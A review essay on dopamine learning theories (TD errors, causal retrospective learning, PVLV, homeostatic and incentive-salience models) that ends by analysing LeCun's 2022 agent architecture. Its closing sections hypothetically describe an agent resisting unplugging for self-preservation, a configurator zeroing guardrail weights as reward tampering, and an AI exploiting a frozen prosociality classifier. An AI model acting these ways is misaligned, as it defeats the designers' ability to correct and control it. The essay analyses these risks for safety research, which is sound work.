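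Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of sound was mostly low-pitched or mostly high-pitched. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made for the same sound, and it shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the sounds, but unexpectedly large or small rewards did not change it.

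Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's brain had predicted it. If the prediction for "left" was 0.2, going left gives an error of 0.8, and after many repetitions the error is near zero. Stimulating dopamine release in this region made mice more likely to repeat the choice paired with it, and destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the region slowed their learning. On its own, such a signal would strengthen any habit, good or bad. In their model, reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum first lead the animal to the right action, and action prediction errors then reinforce it.

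Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting cues with no value, as well as errors in predicting reward. This fits the idea that dopamine helps train a world model.

### A rival theory that works backwards from the reward

All of these refinements keep the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) argues for a different kind of learning, in which an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what came before it. If a cue precedes rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal infers that the cue causes them.

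Looking backwards can give a very different answer from looking forwards. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and food follows ten of the tones, and that food never comes without a tone. Looking forwards, the chance of food after a tone is 10%. Looking backwards, the chance that a tone came before the food is 100%. An animal can convert one into the other with Bayes' rule:

P(food after tone) = P(tone before food) × P(food) / P(tone)

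Here that is 100% × 10/100, or 10%. According to the model, dopamine signals how worthwhile it is to learn the causes of the current event. Sugar's causes are innately worth learning, and a tone's causes become worth learning when the tone comes before sugar. The theory therefore keeps the distinction between innate and learned importance but replaces the rule that connects them.

In most standard experiments, the two theories make similar predictions. Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, the part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sucrose at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD model predicts that the first drops will cause the largest response, because they are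 the least expected, and that the response will then shrink slightly. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth did not simply reflect their discovering that they liked sucrose. The response was also larger after a long gap between drops, whereas the TD model predicts a larger response after a short gap.

The table gives the results of most of the other tests.

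| What the experimenters did | TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taught mice that sucrose follows a tone after 3 seconds | Response to the tone grows together with licking | Response peaked by the time licking to the tone began |
| Lengthened the delay permanently to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the tone, and a dip at 3 seconds | No significant change, and no dip |
| Stopped the sucrose | Response to the tone disappears when licking does | Response continued long after licking stopped |
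| Added unannounced sucrose between trials | No change, if the model covers only the time from tone to sucrose | Response to the tone fell |
| Repeated a tone before its sucrose had arrived | Dip at the repeated tone | A smaller burst |
| Presented two cues in a row before sucrose | Response grows first at the later cue | Responses to both cues grew together |

In the corridor example, the error moved back step by step from the food. Jeong and colleagues looked for a burst that moved gradually from the sucrose back to the tone in the same way, but found that the response to the tone grew in place. Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift earlier in 2022, so the evidence conflicts. The absence of a gradual shift would not by itself rule out prediction errors, since in some models, such as PVLV, the response shifts from reward to cue without a chain of steps.

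In the last test, the experimenters suppressed the dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the arrival of the sucrose. The TD model predicts that this would stop the rest of the chain from forming and that the first cue would produce a dip in dopamine. Yet every animal learned the task, and in each one the first cue came to produce a burst of dopamine. The causal model predicts that the suppression would slow learning but not prevent it.

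Jeong and colleagues tested the TD model with conventional assumptions about how an animal divides time into situations. They acknowledge that the model might fit their data under other assumptions, but object that a theory that allows any assumptions cannot be proved wrong.

### Replies and newer results

Defenders of the TD model have argued that the problem was the conventional assumptions. In the added-sucrose experiment, for example, unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting if the model includes the time between trials. The error at the tone is γV(tone) − V(waiting), so the model then predicts a weaker response to the tone. With V(tone) at 1 and γ at 0.9, the error falls from 0.9 to 0.4 if the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.5.

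Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested this by giving mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue declined. When a different cue preceded them, neither changed. Many rewards arrived without the original cue before them in both conditions, so a model that counts backwards from rewards should predict a decline in either case. Qian and colleagues conclude that the results conflict with the causal model and that a TD model can explain them if it represents the time between trials properly.

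But Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment, in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*. They gave rats two different rewards, and gave extra amounts of one without its cue. The dopamine response to that cue fell, and the causal model fitted the data better than a standard reinforcement-learning model.

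There has been a similar dispute about dopamine ramps. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects. If the TD values are accurate, the error should be zero throughout the approach, as it is in the trained corridor. The TD model can produce a ramp if value climbs more steeply near the goal than it would from discounting alone. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trials themselves, which any explanation now has to account for.

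*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) raises a different problem. The researchers taught two groups of mice that a brief tone preceded sucrose, with one minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for the other.

| | 1-minute gaps | 10-minute gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
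| Trials before mice licked at the tone | 94 | 8.8 |

When the gap was ten times as long, mice learned about ten times as much from each trial, so the total training time needed did not differ. The dopamine results come from only 12 mice, but the pattern in licking held for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and a similar rule held when a shock followed the tone. The learning rate α is a free setting in the TD rule, and making it ten times as high for the group with longer gaps would fit the data, but the basic model does not link α to the time between rewards. The causal model, in which learning happens at rewards and adjusts to how often they come, predicts the relationship. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, that learning depends on how much information a cue provides about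 when the reward will come.

The most direct new evidence for backward learning comes from a January 2026 preprint by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sucrose half the time. One group then heard A repeatedly with no sucrose. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that still brought sucrose. Both groups stopped licking in response to A. When A later brought sucrose again, the first group relearned the link within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned it. According to the causal model, each sucrose drop after B counts as a reward that A did not precede, which gradually erases the memory linking sucrose to A. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at those drops, the memory survived.

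Models based on reward prediction errors can explain part of this by assuming that animals keep separate memories for times when A is rewarded and times when it is not. To test that explanation, the experimenters played A without sucrose for five days before giving the mice rewarded B trials. By then, according to these models, the memory of A should have been safely stored. The mice still relearned A slowly, as if the later rewards had erased the memory.

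This is a serious problem for existing TD models, but the work is a preprint, and the researchers ran the rival models themselves. Burke's study, the ramp study and both of Jeong's come from Vijay Namboodiri's group in San Francisco, so replication by other groups would strengthen the evidence considerably. In their May 2026 review, Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either substantially improve the TD framework or abandon it.

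### Does the brain do reinforcement learning at all?

Some neuroscientists object to the term "reward" because it suggests something in the outside world, such as a drop of juice, whereas the brain has to construct any reward signal from its own internal signals. The term also suggests that an animal maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards, which may not be true.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose model of the brain relies on a split between innate and learned parts, replies that the dispute is mostly about definitions. He agrees that the brain does not run any reinforcement-learning algorithm now found in machine-learning papers. But he argues that if someone published code that worked as the brain does, AI researchers would call it reinforcement learning and put it in their textbooks. Psychologists also used the word "reinforcement" long before computer scientists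 did, for the tendency of animals to repeat actions that turn out well.

His answer to the first objection is convincing, because the standard mathematics already allows reward to be computed inside the animal's skull. The evidence for many discount rates strengthens the second objection, since no single discounted sum would then describe what the animal pursues. Byrnes's broad definition is also easy to meet. Adrian Horridge showed that even headless cockroaches can learn which leg position avoids a shock. Because an animal can meet the definition without anything like a critic, the case for learned values in the brain has to rest on the dopamine experiments, not on whether the animal fits the definition.

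## How do models of animal learning combine innate and learned value?

A TD critic changes the value of a cue only when its prediction is wrong. If a lever has always come before something disgusting, the lever's value stays negative until something better follows it. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats did not behave this way.

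### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

Each of the 12 rats had a thin tube that could deliver liquid straight into its mouth. Occasionally a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater and makes rats gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signaled sugar solution, and a third lever signaled that no liquid would come. The rats' responses to the levers did not affect what they received. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

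The experimenters then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together produce a strong appetite for salt within a day. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so this state was new to the rats. The next day the levers appeared again, at first without any liquid.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, although there was nothing to taste.

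Later that day the experimenters again presented the salt lever and then delivered the salt. The rats now liked the taste, but their approach to the lever did not get stronger. Five days after the test, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

A TD critic cannot explain this. Suppose the salt has a reward of −1 for a normal rat and +1 for a salt-deficient one. After training, the lever has a value of −1, so a newly deficient rat should avoid it. Seeing the lever without salt gives an error of 0 − (−1) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to −0.5 and then to −0.25, but never above zero. A first taste of salt while deficient would give an error of 1 − (−1) = 2 and raise the value to 0, and a second would raise it to 0.5. Only tasting can make the lever attractive, and the rats had not yet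 tasted the salt while deficient.

Giving the critic the body's sodium level as an extra input does not solve the problem. The critic would not have been trained on the lever in the deficient state, so it would have to generalise from the normal state, where the lever had always predicted an unpleasant outcome.

The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and not just how bad the taste had been. That memory is a small piece of what reinforcement learning calls a world model. The experiment was small, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find a metal lever attractive. But that practice would not explain why they approached the salt lever and not the third one.

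### When animals have to taste first

Psychologists test for similar flexibility with devaluation experiments. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. In the test that follows, pressing brings no food. An animal that relies on a stored value for pressing would keep pressing at first, while one that considers the food's current value would press less.

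*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a model of how a food cue might lose value in the brain without new learning. In the model, being full of one food inhibits the neural representation of that food, whether the food itself or a cue has activated it, so the cue loses value immediately.

However, animals often change their actions only after they have eaten the food in the new state, which psychologists call incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which newly salt-deficient rats failed to pursue actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state. They suggest that their own results differed because the experiment used a distinctive cue for salt, which could itself become attractive. A rat deciding whether to perform an action may instead rely on its memory of how good the result was. This explanation fits older reports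 that salt-deficient rats press a lever more if it has been paired with salt, since the lever is both a cue and something to act on. But Robinson and Berridge did not run the cue and action tests side by side.

### PVLV: separate systems for rewards and cues

*PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) models dopamine using separate systems for innate and learned value. The primary value (PV) system handles rewards such as juice, and the learned value (LV) system handles the cues that predict them. Each has an excitatory part, which increases dopamine, and an inhibitory part, which reduces it.

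| Part | Role | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|
| PVe | Responds to the reward itself, with a hardwired value | Lateral hypothalamus |
| PVi | Learns to expect the reward and cancels the response to it | Ventral striatum |
| LVe | Learns which cues accompany reward and responds when they appear | Central nucleus of the amygdala |
| LVi | Learns the same thing more slowly and cancels the response to familiar cues | Ventral striatum |

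Both systems use a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, which compares the reward at this moment with the reward expected at this moment. Unlike the TD rule, it does not include the value of the next situation. On each step, PVi changes by

α (PVe − PVi)

LVe changes by

α (PVe − LVe), but only when a reward is present or PVi expects one

The condition on LVe matters because there is no juice yet when a tone begins, and LVe would otherwise learn that the tone is worth nothing. Dopamine follows PVe − PVi when a reward is present or expected, and LVe − LVi at all other times.

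Suppose a tone plays until juice worth 1 arrives. The learning rate is 0.5 for LVe and 0.3 for PVi. This example leaves out LVi, which learns very slowly.

| Trial | Dopamine at the tone | Dopamine at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

The response to the tone appears on the second trial, however long the tone lasts. If the tone began ten steps before the juice, TD(0) would need ten trials before the value of the first step changed. The response at the tone also grows faster than the response at the juice shrinks. Steven Byrnes notes in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that experiments show this pattern, whereas simple TD learning predicts that the two responses will change at the same rate.

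LVe also has to learn faster than PVi for the model to fully unlearn the tone's value. If the juice stops coming, LVe can adjust only while PVi still predicts juice. If PVi's prediction disappeared first, LVe would stop learning and the tone would keep some of its value.

O'Reilly and colleagues rejected the TD model's chain of predictions for several reasons. A chain works best when the same events follow each other every time, but animals also learn well when the delay varies. A dog learns that a jingling leash means a walk, even if its owner sometimes stops to check email first. The gradual backward shift in the dopamine response was also already in doubt.

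O'Reilly and colleagues compared PVLV with TD(0) in simulations where up to 12 random distractors came between a cue and a possible reward. PVLV still produced a clear response to the cue when the reward came only 10% of the time, while TD(0) failed as delays grew longer and rewards rarer. The comparison did not include TD(λ), which handles gaps better, and they acknowledge that some version of TD could probably do the task.

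In PVLV, LVe learns only from the hardwired signal in PVe. It does not use bootstrapping, which would mean learning from its own output or another prediction, so it cannot drift away from reward as Samuel's checkers program could. If dopamine released in response to a cue could train LVe, each response would increase the value that caused it, and the value would keep growing.

The drawback is that LVe cannot learn about a cue that only predicts another cue. Animals can do this. After learning that a tone predicts food, they will start to respond to a light that predicts the tone. In PVLV, other brain areas handle this second-order conditioning. O'Reilly and colleagues cite evidence that it depends on the basolateral amygdala and not on the central nucleus, where they place LVe. They also predict that adding a third cue to the chain will produce little or no learning, and they found no published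 report of success.

For timing, PVLV relies on an outside signal, perhaps from the cerebellum, that builds up between the cue and the reward. *Timing and expectation of reward* argues that the model does not explain how this signal adjusts to different delays. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) later extended PVLV to cover many findings that do not fit a simple reward prediction error.

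### Homeostatic reinforcement learning: reward as meeting a need

PVLV takes the value of a primary reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives a formula for this value, based on the older idea that animals act to keep their internal state stable.

They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar, temperature and water, each with an ideal level, or set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the present levels, and h₁*, h₂* and so on are the set points, then

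D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set how strongly large deviations count. The reward for an event is the reduction in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and a meal adds 4. The table shows the reward for this meal for two choices of n and m.

| Energy before the meal | Distance from set point, before and after | Reward, n = m = 1 | Reward, n = 4, m = 2 |
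|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (very hungry) | 6, then 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 (hungry) | 4, then 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 (slightly hungry) | 2, then 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (full) | 0, then 4 | −4 | −16 |

The same meal rewards a hungry animal and punishes a full one, although the formula never changes. With n = 4 and m = 2, the meal is also worth more to a very hungry animal than to a hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin require n to be greater than m, and m greater than 1, partly to get this effect. Under their formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the hungry animal is also 6 units short of water, the meal lowers the drive only from √(4⁴ + 6⁴), or about 39.4, to 36, so it is worth about 3.4 instead of 16.

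The penalty for eating when full is probably too harsh for ordinary food. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* notes that most foods remain attractive to an animal close to its ideal state. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt may be the only food known to switch between reward and punishment as the body's needs change. Most foods may remain attractive because the brain has to estimate a meal's effect from its taste, long before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin argue that very tasty food can lead to overeating because the animal overestimates how much the food will reduce its drive.

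Their main theoretical result is that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body close to its set points, as long as the animal discounts the future. The discounted rewards add up to

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ [D(1) − D(2)] + … = D(0) − (1 − γ) [D(1) + γ D(2) + γ² D(3) + …]

The animal cannot change D(0), its drive at the start, so it maximizes the total by minimizing the discounted sum of its later drives. If γ were 1, the drives between the start and the end would cancel, and the animal would have no reason to eat today rather than starve for a week and then eat. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

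The reward is the drop in the animal's drive, D. It is close to a potential-based shaping bonus with −D as the potential, a kind of bonus that doesn't change which behavior is optimal, but it omits the discount factor γ. If γ were included, the reward would give the animal no reason to reduce its hunger.

An ordinary critic can learn from this reward, so the model can explain how animals prepare for a need before it arises. An injection of alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When a cue came before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with simulated agents that could choose to warm themselves when they noticed the cue. The agents learned to do so because warming brought them closer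 to the set point over the following hours. The model also predicts that animals could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold, whereas under a rival theory the cue could trigger only reflexes such as shivering.

### Simulated animals with built-in needs

More recent work has put rewards of this kind into agents and compared their behaviour with that of animals. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, simulated salt-deficient rats repeatedly chose between table salt solution, a solution of another salt, and not drinking. Their probability of drinking fell before their sodium reached its set point, so they avoided overshooting it. Any salt beyond the set point gave a negative prediction error. Similarly, when real rats taste salt, their dopamine neurons fire above their normal rate if the body is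 deficient and below it if the body has enough. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses a homeostatic reward to train neural-network agents that model eating over longer periods.

An agent can also have a built-in drive that does not correspond to a bodily need. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated young zebrafish with an actor, a critic and no outside reward. The fish first learned a world model in one environment, and the researchers froze that model. The fish then learned a second world model in a new environment, where its reward depended on how the current mismatch between the two models compared with the recent mismatch.

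When swimming has no effect on what they see, real zebrafish switch between effort and passivity. The simulated fish did the same when tested in this setting, and its switching was stable, unlike that of agents with several standard curiosity rewards. The reward is only partly fixed, because one model is frozen while the other continues to learn.

### Incentive salience: rescaling a learned value

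Robinson and Berridge explain their salt result with a model that keeps the stored learned value unchanged and adjusts it when the animal meets the cue. Incentive salience is a cue's pull on the animal, or how much the animal "wants" the reward the cue predicts, as distinct from how much it enjoys that reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces incentive salience to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra suggested that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict, and Toates added that this attraction depends on the body's current state.

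Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula by adding a factor κ (kappa) to the usual equation for value. It has two versions:

W(s) = κ r + γ V(s′)

W(s) = r + log κ + γ V(s′)

W is how strongly the cue motivates the animal, r is the learned value of the reward the cue predicts, and V(s′) is the learned value of the next state. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both versions reduce to the ordinary learned value. Hunger raises κ for food cues and a full stomach lowers it, while cues for salt or water have their own κ.

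The first version can make a cue more or less attractive but cannot turn a bad cue into a good one, because κ is always positive. Allowing κ to be negative would reverse the order of the cues. Suppose three strengths of salt solution have learned values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would give 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution would become the best. Adding 2.5 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which preserves their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the second version for the salt experiments.

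In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals from the nucleus accumbens. Rats learned that one tone predicted very salty water and another predicted sugar. At first, only the sugar tone caused strong firing. When the rats first became salt-deficient, the salt tone caused at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even before they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge later found a related pattern in a separate group of rats, using a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and salt deficiency together increased this marker in the nucleus accumbens and the VTA, while deficiency alone increased it less and in fewer areas.

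### What the models predict for the salt lever

The table compares the value each model gives the lever when it first appears to a deficient rat. As before, salt is worth −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a deficient one.

| Model | What salt deficiency changes | Value of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| PVLV, 2007 version | At most, the response to salt once it arrives | −1 |
| Homeostatic reward with a TD critic | The reward for salt once it arrives | −1 |
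| Homeostatic reward with a world model | The reward the rat calculates for the salt it expects | +1 |
| Incentive salience, second version | The lever's pull | −1 + log κ |

The first two models fail for the same reason as a plain TD critic. They may give the right reward for salt, but the lever's learned value cannot change until the salt arrives. A homeostatic reward does explain the result if the rat can use its memory that salt follows the lever and work out what salt would be worth now. (Byrnes reads the result differently, as innate circuits overriding a learned value.)

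The incentive-salience model gives a positive value if κ is above about 2.7, using natural logarithms. It also explains why the lever lost its attraction when the rats' sodium returned to normal, since κ returns to 1 and the old learned value remains. But the formula doesn't specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of salt, whereas the homeostatic formula at least ties the reward to a measurable distance. The incentive-salience model also needs information about which reward each cue predicts, because otherwise salt deficiency could make the sugar lever or the third lever more attractive too. Both successful explanations therefore depend on a memory of the particular outcome as well as a learned value.

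Drug experiments distinguish the two explanations better than salt experiments do. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect sugar after two cues in a row. Some of the rats were given repeated large doses of amphetamine and then a month's rest. The earlier doses, and a fresh dose on the day of the test, each increased ventral pallidum firing, mainly at the second cue. The first version of the κ formula predicts this. If sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and κ rises from 1 to 3, the pull of the second cue rises from 1 to 3, while that of the first cue stays at 0.9 because no sugar immediately follows it.

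A homeostatic reward does not obviously explain the change, since amphetamine does not create a shortage of sugar. Zhang and colleagues think the same process can make people with an addiction crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy. However, the rats received sugar during these tests, so the experiment rules out new learning less clearly than the salt experiment does.

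## How does LeCun's proposed architecture divide a fixed cost from a trainable critic?

A rat that remembers which lever brings salt can work out what salt would be worth to it now, before tasting any. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper posted on OpenReview, proposes an AI agent that would make its harder decisions by a similar calculation. LeCun says that almost all of the paper's ideas had appeared elsewhere; he aimed to assemble them into one design.

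### The modules

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow a sequence of actions |
| Cost | Gives each state, real or predicted, a number for how bad it is |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost |
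| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the task |

LeCun calls the output of the cost module "energy" and compares it to discomfort, so lower is better. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed reward function with the sign reversed, which measures how bad state s is in itself. TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic, which predicts intrinsic costs still to come. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

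IC(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + u₂ IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁ TC₁(s) + v₂ TC₂(s) + …

A robot's intrinsic cost might include terms for damaging forces, overheating and a low battery. LeCun also suggests built-in drives to stand up, explore and seek people's company, and a built-in aversion to their pain.

The configurator sets the weights u and v. If a robot's battery term is 3, its heat term is 2, both weights are 1, and the critic predicts a further cost of 4, the total is 9. Doubling the battery weight raises the total to 12 and makes plans that pass a charging point more attractive.

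LeCun likens the fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala and the trainable critic to part of the prefrontal cortex, though he calls these parallels speculative. PVLV, by contrast, places a learned value in the amygdala.

### How the critic learns

The memory stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost of each step. In the simplest version of training, the critic retrieves an old state, s(t), and the intrinsic cost d steps later. It then adjusts its prediction to reduce the squared error:

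( IC(s(t+d)) − TC(s(t)) )²

Suppose a robot walks towards a furnace and its heat cost over three successive steps is 0, 0 and 5. With d = 2, the critic learns to predict 5 from the first state. Like the cue-learning part of PVLV, it learns directly from the fixed signal, without bootstrapping. But it doesn't learn to predict costs one or three steps ahead. LeCun mentions that a more complex critic could predict the discounted sum of future costs, which would make it an ordinary value function with the sign reversed.

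The memory can also store states that the world model has only imagined, so the critic can learn about furnaces without the agent walking into one. However, the fixed cost is a reliable training target only when the state it scores is accurate. If the world model wrongly predicts that the furnace is cold, the intrinsic cost of the imagined state is 0 and the critic learns that approaching the furnace is safe.

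### How the agent plans

When it plans, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the resulting states, s[1] to s[T]. The cost module scores them all, and the actor changes the actions to reduce the total:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The agent carries out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again.

In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent has to act to find out what it is. LeCun's agent contains its own cost function and can apply it to imagined states. The cost and the world model are differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to any action would change the predicted cost. If turning a wheel slightly further left would lower the cost, the actor can adjust the plan in that direction without first trying the turn.

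Planning is slow, so the agent also trains a policy to imitate the actions that planning produces. LeCun calls the fast policy Mode-1 and planning Mode-2, after Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2". In Mode-1 the agent acts without using the world model or the cost.

### Counting the same cost more than once

Taken literally, the planning formula has a problem if the critic predicts a sum of future costs. Suppose the plan has three steps, the intrinsic costs are c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and the critic perfectly predicts the undiscounted total of all later costs. Then:

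C(s[1]) = c₁ + (c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + …)

C(s[2]) = c₂ + (c₃ + c₄ + …)

C(s[3]) = c₃ + (c₄ + …)

These add up to c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ + 3c₄ + …, which counts the first step's cost once and the third step's cost three times. Planning methods usually add the critic's estimate only at the last step, which gives c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + (c₄ + …) and counts every cost once.

The difference can change which plan the agent chooses. In a hypothetical example, a robot can cross rough ground immediately or take a smooth path with a small bump at the end.

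| Route | Cost at steps 1, 2, 3 | True total | Critic added at every step | Critic added at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth path | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

With the critic at every step, the robot chooses the rough ground, although its cost is twice as high. Discounting in the critic reduces the error but does not remove it. If γ is 0.9, costs at the first three steps have weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The simple critic that predicts a single later cost causes less error. With d = 2, the total counts the cost at step three twice, counts those at steps one, two, four and five once, and omits later costs.

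This mixes value into the reward, but LeCun probably didn't intend it. He says the critic should anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the world model, which fits a critic that estimates costs beyond the end of the plan. His equation for C(s) is also correct for a one-step plan. He also uses the critic to score progress on subgoals, such as whether a nut is on its screw. Such a term can reasonably apply at every step because it does not forecast the same intrinsic costs again. Anyone building the system would have to separate these two uses.

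### Why LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" or "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If learning could change this cost, an agent could reduce its discomfort by no longer registering damage instead of by avoiding it.

LeCun also wants some of the fixed cost terms to act as safety guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs. Designers would write these terms once, and the agent would have to account for them in every plan. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun told Newsweek that people can give goals to systems with his kind of world model and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

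The 2022 design supports a weaker claim than this, because a guardrail that takes the form of a cost discourages an action without forbidding it. If waving a knife near people adds 10 to the total cost but lowers it by 12 elsewhere, the agent will choose the plan with the knife. Designers could make that cost very high or discard any plan that breaks the rule, but either method works only if the world model predicts the violation. In Mode-1, the agent acts without checking the cost, so its safety depends on how well the policy has copied safe plans.

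The configurator is another weak point. The terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, because complex adjustments could make the basic drives and guardrails hard to control. But he does not specify how the configurator would learn. If it learned by trying to lower the total cost, it could easily do so by setting the weights to zero, which would be a form of reward tampering.

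LeCun adds that nothing outside the agent should be able to modify the intrinsic cost either. This would protect the cost from sabotage but also prevent the agent's designers from correcting a mistake in it.

### What should the intrinsic cost contain?

Steven Byrnes thinks an architecture like LeCun's might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first works out what to write in the intrinsic cost, a hard problem that nobody has solved.

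Some of the drives LeCun suggests could make an agent harder to control. A robot with a built-in cost for low energy has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and a curious robot has a reason to resist confinement. According to Byrnes, leaving out such drives would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn, and even an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell can do more towards that goal if it stays switched on and gains resources. Treating the agent well would not solve the problem either, because the agent would return kindness for its own sake only if it had a built-in motive to do so.

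LeCun proposes social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes sketches how an engineer might build one. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for signs of states and events such as joy, praise and pain. The engineer trains a neural network to predict their scores, then freezes it and installs it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes calls this classifier the "Prosociality Score Model".

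He imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on an endless heroin drip, for which they deliriously thank it. The classifier might score this scene very highly. He doesn't think the AI would necessarily seek it out, but sees no strong reason to expect it wouldn't. In another example, the AI enjoys films of happy people and starts editing its own. It discovers that certain odd textures produce enormous scores, because the classifier's training data contained nothing like them.

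Freezing the classifier prevents the agent from corrupting it, but experience then can't correct its mistakes, and a critic trained on its scores would learn them. The critic can also misjudge unfamiliar plans, and a planner may exploit those errors. Byrnes guesses that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. In his view it is short enough to write down, but nobody has worked out what it is.

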